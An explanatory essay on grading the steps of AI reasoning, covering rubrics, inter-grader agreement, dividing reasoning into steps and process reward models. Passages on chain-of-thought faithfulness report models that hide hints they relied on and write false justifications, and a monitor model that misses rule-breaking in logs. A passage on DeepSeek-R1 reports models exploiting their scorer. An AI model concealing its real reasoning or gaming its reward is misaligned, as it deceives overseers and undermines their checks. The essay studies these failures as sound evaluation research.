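# Grading the path an AI takes to a solution, and why mechanical rules for it fall short

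## What process grading is and what mechanical rules would have to do

Process grading means scoring the steps an AI system takes to reach a solution, as well as or instead of the solution itself. It applies to systems that leave a record of their work: language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and agents, which are models that carry out a task by running commands, searching files and calling other software. Developers use the scores to compare models, find out why an attempt failed and train the next model. The scores are more useful when they do not depend on who assigned them, so graders write their rules down. The more ambitious graders look for rules that a person or a program could follow without judgement. It is far less clear that such rules can exist for open-ended work like a proof or a diagnosis than for multiplication.

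### The basic terms

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes three lines: 17 × 20 = 340; 17 × 4 = 78; 340 + 78 = 408. The answer is right only because two mistakes cancel (17 × 4 is 68, and 340 + 78 is 418). *Outcome grading* scores only the final answer or finished product, so 408 earns full marks. *Process grading* scores the steps, so only the first line would pass. The *trajectory* is the record of the attempt, in order. Here it is the three lines; for an agent repairing software, it would be the agent's written reasoning, every command it ran and whatever the computer returned.

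Alibaba Group's *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) gives a typical example of outcome grading. A program converts the model's final answer to a standard form and compares it with the answer key, so nobody has to read the working. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0, with a small tolerance where a problem allows decimals.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, usually with points. The one in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 7, with 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for a nearly correct one with minor errors or small gaps, and 1 for substantial progress of a kind that the guidelines for the problem mention. This rubric sits inside a prompt that casts a language model as an expert Olympiad grader. A language model in that role, applying a rubric or judging steps, is a *model grader*. (A process reward model is a different tool, which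 developers train specifically to give each step a score.)

A *marking scheme* is a rubric for one problem, with points for stages of its solution. In *IMO 2024 and 2025*, vEnhance (2025) describes drafting one as a coordinator, an official grader at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for a problem about a snail crossing a grid of hidden monsters. The scheme gave one point for the idea that handles the easier case and one for the idea that handles the harder case, and most scripts scored 0, 1 or 7.

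### Why anyone grades the path

Reading the working takes much longer than checking an answer, but one reason to do it is that real solutions sometimes reach the right answer through cancelling errors or luck. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They used physicists' annotations and a separate debate between models to determine whether each answer was right and where the first false step was. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 contained a false step, or about one in six. They labelled the first false claim whether or not the conclusion depended on it, so some of those arguments would survive a small repair. But a solution that skipped a proof it needed could still count as having no false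 step.

The rate is much higher in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), which covers 10,734 pieces of reasoning from three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Between 50% and 69% of their correct answers came with flawed reasoning. These models were far weaker, and their reasoning counted as flawed if it scored below 0.8 for quality, rather than if it contained a false statement. Neither figure is a general rate at which models are right for wrong reasons, because the rate depends on how a flaw is defined, and the results of any set of grading rules would depend on that definition too.

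When the task is to prove a statement, the grader has to grade the argument, because there is no final number to compare with a key. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for students under 20, sets six problems worth seven points each. Contestants have to supply rigorous arguments with no logical errors or missing conditions, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*.

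In July 2026 AI systems earned full marks on that standard for the first time, when Huawei's Celia and dots-note-3.0, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote), each scored 42 out of 42. According to The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants sat the exam, and Xiaohongshu said its solutions went to the organisers for grading. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored 42. Deedy Das, an investor, ran the problems through four more systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported 42 for each. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) adds that agents built on Anthropic's Claude graded those four, while the organisers graded the two Chinese entries. A separate run in the *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) gave 7 for a complete argument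 and 0 if any step that the proof depends on lacked a proof. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems under this rule. Other frontier models audited the proofs, and three past Olympiad medallists reviewed the audits.

In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) report entering a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models in the same contest. The official graders gave it 30 points, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. It earned full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. Under an all-or-nothing rule, it would have scored 28 and missed gold by a point. Moshkov and colleagues' model graders put the total at about 32 because they gave the two unsolved problems more credit than the official graders did.

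A failed attempt may also contain much correct work. *EngTrace* (2025) is a benchmark of engineering problems, each with a list of milestones, which are intermediate quantities in a reference derivation. Wrong answers from four of the models tested still stated between 46% and 59% of the milestones, while chance would account for at most 17.5%. Up to a quarter of those wrong answers reached every milestone and went wrong only at the end. Outcome grading gives all of these answers zero, the same score as an answer that is nonsense from the first line.

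To repair a failed solution, you need to know where it went wrong. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a panel of models that lists the defects in a solution and ties each one to a numbered step. In one Olympiad solution, a panel member flagged step 3, the claim that every root of a certain polynomial, apart from 1, has absolute value below 1. In the simplest case the polynomial is r² + r − 2, which factors as (r − 1)(r + 2), so −2 is a root and the claim is false. The rest of that part of the solution depended on it. The researchers also tested whether such a diagnosis helps a model correct its work. They asked a model to retry 877 of its attempts at problems from a 2026 American contest, all attempts in which the panel had found defects. The retries were correct 71.2% of the time when the model was given only the locations of the defective steps, and 76.2% when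 it was also given a description of each defect and its severity.

### Right diagnosis, poor list

A medical study shows that grades for the stages of a problem can differ from the grade for its ending. Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (JAMA Network Open, 13 April 2026). In each case, the model first used the patient's history and examination to give a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the findings so far. In later stages it had to choose tests, make a final diagnosis and choose a treatment.

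The models were:

- from OpenAI, GPT-4o, o1, o1-Pro, o3-Mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5
- from Anthropic, Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet and 4.5 Opus
- from Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.0 Flash and 3.0 Pro
- from DeepSeek, V3 and R1
- from xAI, Grok 3 and Grok 4.

Newer models have since replaced all of them, and Rao and colleagues left optional reasoning settings switched off.

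Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reprints a press release from the hospital group behind the study. It says that every model reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once it had all the information, but failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time. The journal article is a little more guarded, describing failure rates for the differential as "often exceeding 0.80". Grading only the final diagnosis would have hidden these failures.

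But the marking rule accounts for much of the 80%. Medical students matched each free-text response to a list of options, and a response counted as fully correct only if it included every right option and no wrong one. The failure rate is the share of questions not answered fully correctly, so a list that omits one condition out of six fails, just as a list with nothing right does. In the same article, Rao and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on five kinds of question as the corners of a pentagon and took the area as a share of the full pentagon. A model with perfect accuracy at four corners and 0.20 at the fifth would cover 0.68 of it. Grok 4 covered 0.78, so its accuracy on the differential must have been at least 0.45, and many of the failed lists must have been partly right.

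The models also received the next batch of information whether or not their list was any good, so a correct final diagnosis does not mean that a model would have reached it from its own differential. A different rule, applied to different cases, gave a much more favorable result. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports on a study by Brodeur and colleagues, published in Science on 30 April 2026, in which physicians rated differential diagnoses for 76 emergency cases without knowing who had written them. At triage, when least is known, the model's diagnosis was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, against 50.0% to 55.3% for attending physicians. The two studies do not contradict each other, since "nearly correct" earns credit in one and counts as failure in the other, and Rao and colleagues had no physicians to compare with. I would interpret the two results differently depending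 on the purpose, because a missed condition may be minor in a teaching exercise but serious on a ward.

### Three demands on a mechanical rule

Rao and colleagues call their rubric "deterministic", and that is one of the things a fully mechanical specification would have to be. It would have to meet three demands together:

- Coverage: the rules yield a score for every possible path, including paths that nobody thought of when writing them.
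- Determinacy: all competent graders who apply the rules to the same path arrive at the same score.
- Validity: the score tracks the quality that the graders meant to measure.

Coverage and determinacy are easy to achieve if validity doesn't matter. A rule that gives a proof one point for every hundred words, up to seven, covers every proof because every proof has a length. Once graders agree on whether a formula counts as a word, they will all give the same score, and a few lines of code could replace them. But the rule is useless, because a page of padding would score higher than an elegant half-page proof.

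A rule that drops one of the other demands is no harder to write. The difficulty is meeting all three at once. "Award whatever a committee of experts would think fair" covers every path and aims at the right quality, but two committees may disagree. A formal proof checker, which verifies every step of a proof written in its own language, gives a determinate and valid verdict on whether the logic holds, but it cannot check a proof in ordinary English.

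Validity is the hardest of them to establish. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, defines it causally. The quality being measured has to exist, and differences in it have to cause the differences in scores. The chapter gives the example of a coding test that has very stable results but takes its questions from a popular tutorial site. If the top models are the ones that trained on that site, the test measures memory, however stable the rankings are. Validity also depends on what a score is taken to measure, so word count is valid when it is used to measure length.

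Determinacy requires more than reproducibility, which means getting the same score when the grading is repeated. One model grader may return the same score every time while another model, using the same rubric, consistently returns a different one. In the clinical study, a single evaluator scored each response, so the published figures don't show whether a second evaluator would have agreed.

Rubric writers often make determinacy easier to achieve by allowing fewer scores. The model grader in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) could give only four: 7 for a complete proof, 6 or 5 for a proof with one or two minor local defects, and 0 for anything else. Scores of 5 and above counted as solved, and a panel of Olympiad medallists agreed with that verdict on 48 of 50 proofs. However, a proof with one serious gap gets the same score as a blank page, and someone still has to decide which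 defects are minor.

### Kappa, or agreement beyond chance

To measure determinacy, researchers have two or more graders score the same work and count how often they agree. The raw count can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders each judge the same 100 steps:

| | Grader B: correct | Grader B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A: correct | 84 | 6 | 90 |
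| Grader A: wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 steps, so raw agreement is 0.88. But each of them marks 90% of steps correct, and two graders who did that at random, without reading anything, would both say "correct" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the steps and both say "wrong" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the graders actually cover:

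kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value fits the error counts in the table, and finding errors is usually a grader's job. Of the 16 steps that at least one grader marked wrong, the graders agreed on only 4.

Yeadon and colleagues had this problem in a pilot. Their annotators also had to judge whether each solution was coherent, and 92.2% of the 103 judgements had the same value. Two annotators who each chose that value at random 92.2% of the time would both choose it about 85% of the time. The judgement carried almost no information, and the researchers dropped it from the main study.

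The medallists' agreement on 48 out of 50 should be read with the same care. If both sides accepted half of the proofs, 96% agreement gives a kappa of 0.92; if both accepted nine in ten, it gives 0.78. A few disagreements lower kappa sharply when errors are rare, so it is best read alongside the raw agreement and the table of counts behind it. Kappa also doesn't measure validity, since two graders applying the word-count rule to a varied set of proofs would reach a kappa of 1.

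Plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, which suits a verdict of correct or wrong but not a scale from 0 to 7. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 7 against a 6 counts as 1 and a 7 against a 0 counts as 49. It then compares the total with what would be expected if the graders had assigned their usual mix of scores at random. As with plain kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Because small differences add so little to the total, two graders can get a high value on a set of proofs with widely spread scores even if one always scores exactly one point lower than the other.

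## Recording the path and dividing it into steps

Two graders can agree about a step only if they have the same record and divide it in the same places. For a language model, the record is usually its *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working toward an answer. This text can leave out something that decided the answer. It also has no natural units, so someone has to choose where one step ends and the next begins.

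### What written reasoning leaves out

In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic measured how often models omit a hint they used from their chain of thought. They added hints, such as a suggested answer, to multiple-choice prompts. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to Exame (2026). In a further experiment the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those choices without mentioning the hint.

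Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar tests on 12 later models with publicly available weights. How often they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed them, so a grader who reads only the answer and its explanation would miss most of them.

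Some providers show users only a summary of the reasoning, so outside graders have to grade the summary instead of the reasoning itself. Official testers may also face restrictions. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AI Security Institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and the institute said this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

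A fuller record doesn't always help the grader, either. In one of the institute's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra checked logs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has not explained the difference or said how many logs the comparison covered. In other tests, the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

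The rate of omission also depends on who counts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed an answer:

- a search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases
- the same search, with a panel of three models to judge whatever it missed, gave 82.6%
- Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

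The last two methods disagreed most about hints that took the form of someone's suggested answer. Among these, 883 cases passed the search and panel but failed with Claude, and only 2 went the other way. Agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.06). Much of the gap comes from the difference between mentioning a hint and relying on it. The choice of method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first under one method and seventh under the other. Anthropic's 25% and 39% therefore apply to particular models under a particular test and are not directly comparable with other studies' figures.

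### When an unmentioned hint still acts through the steps

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025; ACL 2026) object to the test itself. They argue that a short text cannot report everything that influenced a model's computation, so an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting the reasoning.

To test this, they separated two routes by which a hint could reach the answer. Let *x* be the plain question and *x*ₕ the question with the hint. Let *c* be the reasoning that the model writes for the plain question, and *c*ₕ the reasoning that it writes for the hinted one without mentioning the hint. If *p* is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer, then:

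direct effect = *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

In the second line, the model gets the plain question both times and only the reasoning changes, so any difference must come through the written steps. For a hint attributed to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two.

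They also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to almost 0.9 for Gemma but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. This fits the idea that single samples are incomplete. But extra samples made little difference for these models when the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, so incompleteness does not explain every omission.

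The evidence is limited mostly to models with three to eight billion parameters, although some of the effects also appeared in models with 32 and 70 billion. The model used to detect mentions of hints did so poorly, with 36% precision and 31% recall. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on cases where none of the hint's words appeared, and their findings held. They don't claim that all written reasoning is faithful. Models trained to reason at length mention such hints significantly more often than others, according to *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025).

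Whether the written steps are enough evidence depends on what the grade is for. A grader checking whether a proof is valid can mark the text as it stands, because validity doesn't depend on what led the model to write it. But the text is only partial evidence of how the model found its answer, since every step may be true even if a hint determined the conclusion.

### Where one step ends

Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step, as *TRACES* (2026) notes. The most common rule, according to *PDCR* (2026), starts a new step at every line break or at the end of every sentence. A short program can apply this rule, and everyone who runs the program gets the same steps.

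However, the pieces may make little sense by themselves. *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution in which a small Qwen model simplifies an expression with complex numbers. Cutting it at blank lines makes "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" one step and the equation it introduces the next. The rule suits code even less, because code has nested logic. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) warns that models that score steps can penalise valid partial steps just because the cut fell at an awkward point.

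Xiong and colleagues divide solutions by their logic instead. Under their rules, each step has one purpose and an unbroken line of reasoning, and a new step begins when the solver enters a new phase, such as checking the answer. They had a large model divide solutions by these rules, then trained two smaller models to mark the divisions as they wrote. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for one model and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the other, while accuracy on a maths test barely changed.

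But deciding what counts as one purpose takes judgement. The large model divided each solution eight times, and the researchers kept every version that followed the format and reproduced the text exactly. The versions didn't have to agree on where to divide the solution.

Other projects don't constrain how the solver writes, and have a second model divide the answer into steps afterwards. *K12Vista* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a benchmark of 33,000 Chinese school science questions. A model grader divides each answer into steps, marks each step and explains the mark. Its agreement with five experts had a kappa of 0.88 when it graded only final answers and 0.75 when it graded step by step. The lower figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the division into steps and how much from the marks.

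*MMReason* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of questions with images, uses GPT-4o to divide each solution into steps, compare each step with a reference solution, and mark it correct, incorrect or unverifiable. Unverifiable steps get half a point. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. It scored 42.1% for its steps, against 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the two were almost level on final answers, at 25.7% and 25.1%. GPT-4o's steps may have been better, or its own style may have been easier for it to divide and approve.

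Developers can also make the solver label its own steps. The training method in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires a "Step" heading before each one, and a solution without valid headings gets no credit for its process. This rule is unambiguous, but it gives a sound argument in the wrong format the same process credit as no argument.

Two other methods divide the text without considering its meaning. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) groups a roughly fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and extends each group to the next line break. Other researchers divide the text where the model's confidence about its next token changes. This method requires access to the model's internals, and *TRACES* reports that it often separates equations that belong together.

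In an agent's log, the tool call is a more obvious boundary. An agent that opens a file, edits it and runs the tests has made three calls, and the log records where each begins and ends. Graders can agree on that count without reading the contents. But the steps are very unequal, because one call may list a folder while another runs a script that does most of the task. Graders also have to decide whether the reasoning between two calls is a separate step or part of the call before or after it.

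### One solution, several scores

Once the steps are fixed, the simplest way to combine the verdicts is the formula that Li and colleagues use:

score = correct steps / all steps

Every step counts equally, so the score depends on the cut. Suppose a solver has to add the numbers from 1 to 10 and writes:

1. Pair each number with its partner (1 with 10, 2 with 9 and so on); each pair sums to 11.
2. There are 10 pairs.
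3. The total is 110.
4. This counts each number twice, so the answer is 55.

The answer is right, and step 1 is true. Step 2 is false on the usual reading, since ten numbers make only five pairs. Step 3 follows from step 2, because 10 × 11 = 110, but 110 is not the sum of the numbers. Step 4 corrects for the double counting.

A grader who requires each statement to be true rejects steps 2 and 3, while one who checks only whether each step follows from the one before rejects just step 2. A grader who stops at the first error fails the whole solution at step 2.

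Merging steps 2 to 4 gives a single step: "There are 10 pairs, which total 110, but this counts each number twice, so the answer is 55." This argument is sound, because if every number takes a turn at being paired with its partner, there are ten pairings and each number appears in two of them. The solution now has two steps, and both are correct.

| How the grader cuts and judges | Correct steps | Score |
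|---|---|---|
| Four steps; step 3 is wrong because 110 is not the sum | 1 and 4 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Four steps; step 3 is right because it follows from step 2 | 1, 3 and 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Two steps, with 2 to 4 merged | both | 2/2 = 1.00 |

The solver's reasoning is the same in every row. Merging raised the score because it put the mistake and its correction in the same step.

Merging steps can also lower a score, as it would in Xiong and colleagues' example with complex numbers. With *z* = *x* + *yi*, the solver simplifies *z* − *i* + 2 to (*x* + 2) + *yi*, which loses the −*i*. Splitting at blank lines divides the passage up to and including this error into four steps. The first three contain no error, though one is only the introductory phrase, so the score is 3/4. Splitting by logical step merges all four into one step, which is wrong, so the score is 0.

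The formula also rewards padding. If *N* of *M* steps are correct and the solver adds *k* true but useless ones, the score becomes (*N* + *k*)/(*M* + *k*). Adding six such steps would raise the lowest score in the table from 2/4 to 8/10.

Long reasoning has much the same effect. Xiong and colleagues found that, for most openly available models that reason at length, splitting the reasoning at blank lines gives more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each. If the score is the share of correct steps, a solution with one fatal error scores 0.99 when it has 150 steps, compared with 0.83 when it has six.

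One remedy is to count the steps of a reference solution instead of the solver's. In *DRT*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) divide the number of reference steps that a solver reproduces by the total number in the reference, and use the result as partial credit for wrong answers in training. Suppose the reference for the sum is "each pair makes 11; there are five pairs; the answer is 55". A solver that reproduces two of these three steps scores 2/3, however anyone divides the solver's text. But the score still depends on how someone divided the reference. If the reference combined its first two steps into "there are five pairs of 11", the same solver would reproduce only one of two steps and score 1/2.

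Another approach makes the total independent of the cut. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trains a model to estimate, after every token, what score the finished answer will get. A step's contribution is the change in that estimate from its beginning to its end. If the estimates after three steps are *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃, the contributions add up as follows:

*s*₁ + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*s*₃ − *s*₂) = *s*₃

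Merging two neighbouring steps adds their contributions together and leaves the total unchanged. The total is the model's score for the complete answer, so the steps show where that score came from without changing it. In one test, an answer listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of the 8. The model's estimate fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered as correct ones followed. The estimate is a forecast of the outcome, so it can stay high after a false step if the solver is likely to recover.

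### Why DeepSeek gave up step-scoring models

DeepSeek ran into the problem of defining steps while it was developing R1, one of the models in Anthropic's hint experiment. Its developers tried process reward models and gave three reasons for abandoning them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

- It is hard to define a fine-grained step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be unsatisfactory, and labelling by people does not scale.
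- A model that learns from another model's scores ends up exploiting the scorer, and retraining the scorer takes more computing power and complicates the process.

For reasoning tasks, the developers instead rewarded correct final answers and a required format, in which the solver makes a single division, using tags to separate its reasoning from its answer. They found step scores useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. They also cautioned that their failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

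*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar failure. The researchers split reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks and explicit tags, and scored the steps with model graders, fixed rules and measures of the solver's uncertainty. None of these attempts gave a useful training signal for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Any plausible signal was specific to the task and differed substantially between linear algebra and logical inference.

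StepWiser offers some contrary evidence. Xiong and colleagues tested their step judge on ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,500 solutions to maths problems in which human annotators marked the first false step. Their best single-pass score was 61.9 out of 100, against 39.7 for a conventional step-scoring model trained on the same type of labels. Both used the logical cut, so the gain came from how the researchers trained the judge. Labelling the training steps took about 14 days on eight A100 processors, even though the solutions averaged about seven steps. The researchers lacked the computing resources to try the method on models that reason at length.

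## What a step score measures: correctness, chance of success or progress

Graders who divide a solution into the same steps can still score different things. One may score whether a step is correct, another how likely the solver is to reach a correct answer from there, and another whether the step brought the solver closer to the answer. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use the term "process reward model" both for models that judge whether each step is correct and for models that estimate the chance of a correct final answer.

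### Three definitions

Let *s*ₜ be step number *t*, and let *P*ₜ be the prefix that ends with it, including the question. *Correctness* depends only on the text:

*C*ₜ = 1 if *s*ₜ is true and follows from *P*ₜ₋₁, and 0 otherwise

*Chance of success* depends on who continues:

*V*ₜ = the probability that a given solver, continuing from *P*ₜ, reaches the correct answer

Researchers estimate this probability with rollouts, which are continuations sampled from the prefix. If *K* of *N* rollouts end in the right answer, the estimate is *K*/*N*. *Progress* is the change from one prefix to the next:

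*A*ₜ = *V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁

Step 2 of the sum from 1 to 10, "There are 10 pairs", is false on the usual reading, but it does no harm if the solver later halves the total. Suppose solver A halves it in 9 of 10 rollouts and solver B in only 2. Suppose also that, starting from step 1, A reaches 55 in 9 of 10 rollouts and B in 8.

| | Solver A | Solver B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of step 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of success after step 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
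| Chance of success after step 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Progress made by step 2 | 0 | −0.6 |

The sentence is the same in both columns, so its score of 0.9 or 0.2 depends on both the step and the solver. Progress depends on both too. If step 4, which does the halving, raises both solvers to 1.0, it earns 0.1 with A and 0.8 with B. It earns more with B because the weaker solver was less likely to find the correction unaided. If a solver always succeeds from the question alone, every step of a correct solution makes zero progress, including the one with the decisive idea.

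### After the first error

Correctness becomes hard to apply once a solution has gone wrong, although it looks like the simplest of the three measures. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, count a step as an error if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what precedes it. They argue that later steps inherit the error, so whether each of them is correct is no longer well defined. Step 3 of the sum is an example, because it follows from the false step 2.

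They respond by labeling prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix gets 1 if it contains an error and 0 otherwise, so the label can never go back from 1 to 0. The four prefixes of the sum get 0, 1, 1, 1. A grader therefore only has to report where the label changes, or that there is no error. This *first-error convention* makes agreement easier, because two graders who both place the first error at step 2 give the same labels even if they disagree about every later step.

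The convention also discards a lot of information. Step 4 repairs the mistake, but its prefix gets the same label as step 3's. A solution with one slip gets the same labels as one that turns into nonsense at that point. The convention suits arguments that run straight from start to finish, which are the only kind Jia and colleagues' main definition covers. They treat backtracking separately.

The convention also gives step scores a precise meaning. Let *r*ₜ be the probability that step *t* is correct, given that all earlier steps are. Gadetsky and colleagues then use:

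probability that the first error is at step *j* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ)

If the four steps of the sum score 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, the probability of a first error at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.19.

### Valid but useless steps

A step can be true and follow from what precedes it, yet contribute nothing to the solution. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, tested whether scorers detect such steps. They inserted valid but inefficient steps, such as exact repeats, paraphrases, circular arguments and irrelevant truths, into 7,473 worked solutions to school maths problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model with 72 billion parameters, accepted 84% of the exact repeats, compared with 95% of the original steps. Its 7-billion-parameter version accepted about 97% of the repeats and 96% of the originals.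 These results are reasonable if the score means correctness, since a repeated truth is still true, but poor if a developer wants the score to reward useful work.

Lee and Yu built a separate measure of usefulness from four signals: how closely a step resembles the one before it, how closely it resembles the question, how much information it holds for its length and how much it changes the context. The measure caught every exact repeat, but it left only a little over half of the original steps untouched and marked most of the others for merging with their neighbours. When a model shortened solutions on this basis, it removed 31% of their tokens, and accuracy fell only from 82.0% to 81.1%. Deleting half of the steps at random lowered accuracy to 66.7%. Deleting the steps that seemed to make little progress, instead of merging them, lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points, so the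 solutions depended on some of those steps.

They tested inserted steps because people often disagree about which steps of an ordinary solution are necessary. Several routes may be valid, and a step that is necessary on one can be unnecessary on another.

In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) instead had mathematics teachers label each step for relevance, meaning that it addresses a necessary part of the problem, and for coherence, meaning that it follows from the earlier steps. When a solution to a school problem contained an error, it still reached the right answer 52% of the time if all its steps were relevant and coherent, and 24% of the time otherwise. The sample had only about 50 such solutions.

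Do and colleagues also had models judge each step without seeing what came after it, to avoid hindsight. With Qwen2.5-32B on the school problems, agreement with the human labels for correctness rose to 93%, from 72% when the model judged whole solutions. Agreement on relevance rose by less than two points, and agreement on coherence fell by one point. Hindsight may be harmful when judging whether a step is right, but a grader sometimes needs it to judge whether a step is useful, for example to see whether a lemma is ever used later.

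### How developers build a process reward model

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers change its output so that it gives a number between 0 and 1 at the end of each step. They then train it on labelled steps, with a penalty that grows with the gap between its number and the label. Whether the model learns to score correctness, chance of success or progress depends on the labels.

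The early labels came from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) gave annotators a school maths problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. A step was a major mistake if it was false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. The rule therefore tested both whether a step was correct and whether the solver could continue from it without undoing it. Uesato and colleagues dropped about 20% of the data because the annotators often disagreed with others or the problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels.

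In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected PRM800K at OpenAI, a dataset still in wide use. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. Labelers rated a step neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, positive if it also moved towards the solution, and negative otherwise. In most of the labelling, they stopped at the first negative step. They saw the final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one route.

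The distinction between neutral and positive steps is an attempt to label progress by eye. It made little difference when choosing solutions. Lightman and colleagues had their scorer pick the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. It picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems when neutral steps counted as good and 77.4% when they counted as bad, a difference of four problems.

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, computed labels from rollouts instead. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. A smaller model wrote eight continuations from each step, and a program compared their final answers with the key. The *soft label* is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer, and the *hard label* is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. They labeled about 440,000 solutions this way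 and used the hard labels for training.

To check the labels, Wang, Li and colleagues marked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four rollouts matched in 86% of cases, but accuracy fell with more rollouts. The arithmetic explains why. If a solver has chance *V* of recovering from a false step, the chance that the step gets a hard label of 1 from *N* rollouts is:

1 − (1 − *V*)ᴺ

For solver B and step 2 of the sum, with *V* = 0.2, this is 0.59 with four rollouts, 0.83 with eight and more than 0.99 with 32, so more rollouts make the wrong label more likely. Soft labels converge as *N* grows, but to the chance of success, here 0.2, rather than to correctness.

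*Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used a binary search to reduce the computation the procedure needs. The program runs rollouts from the middle of a solution. If any reaches the right answer, it looks for the first error in the second half, and otherwise in the first half. It keeps halving the section this way until it finds the error. A solution with 150 steps then needs about eight tests instead of 150. The search relies on the assumption that a prefix containing an error cannot lead to the right answer. This assumption fails for Solver A, because a test at step 2 would succeed and send the search past the mistake.

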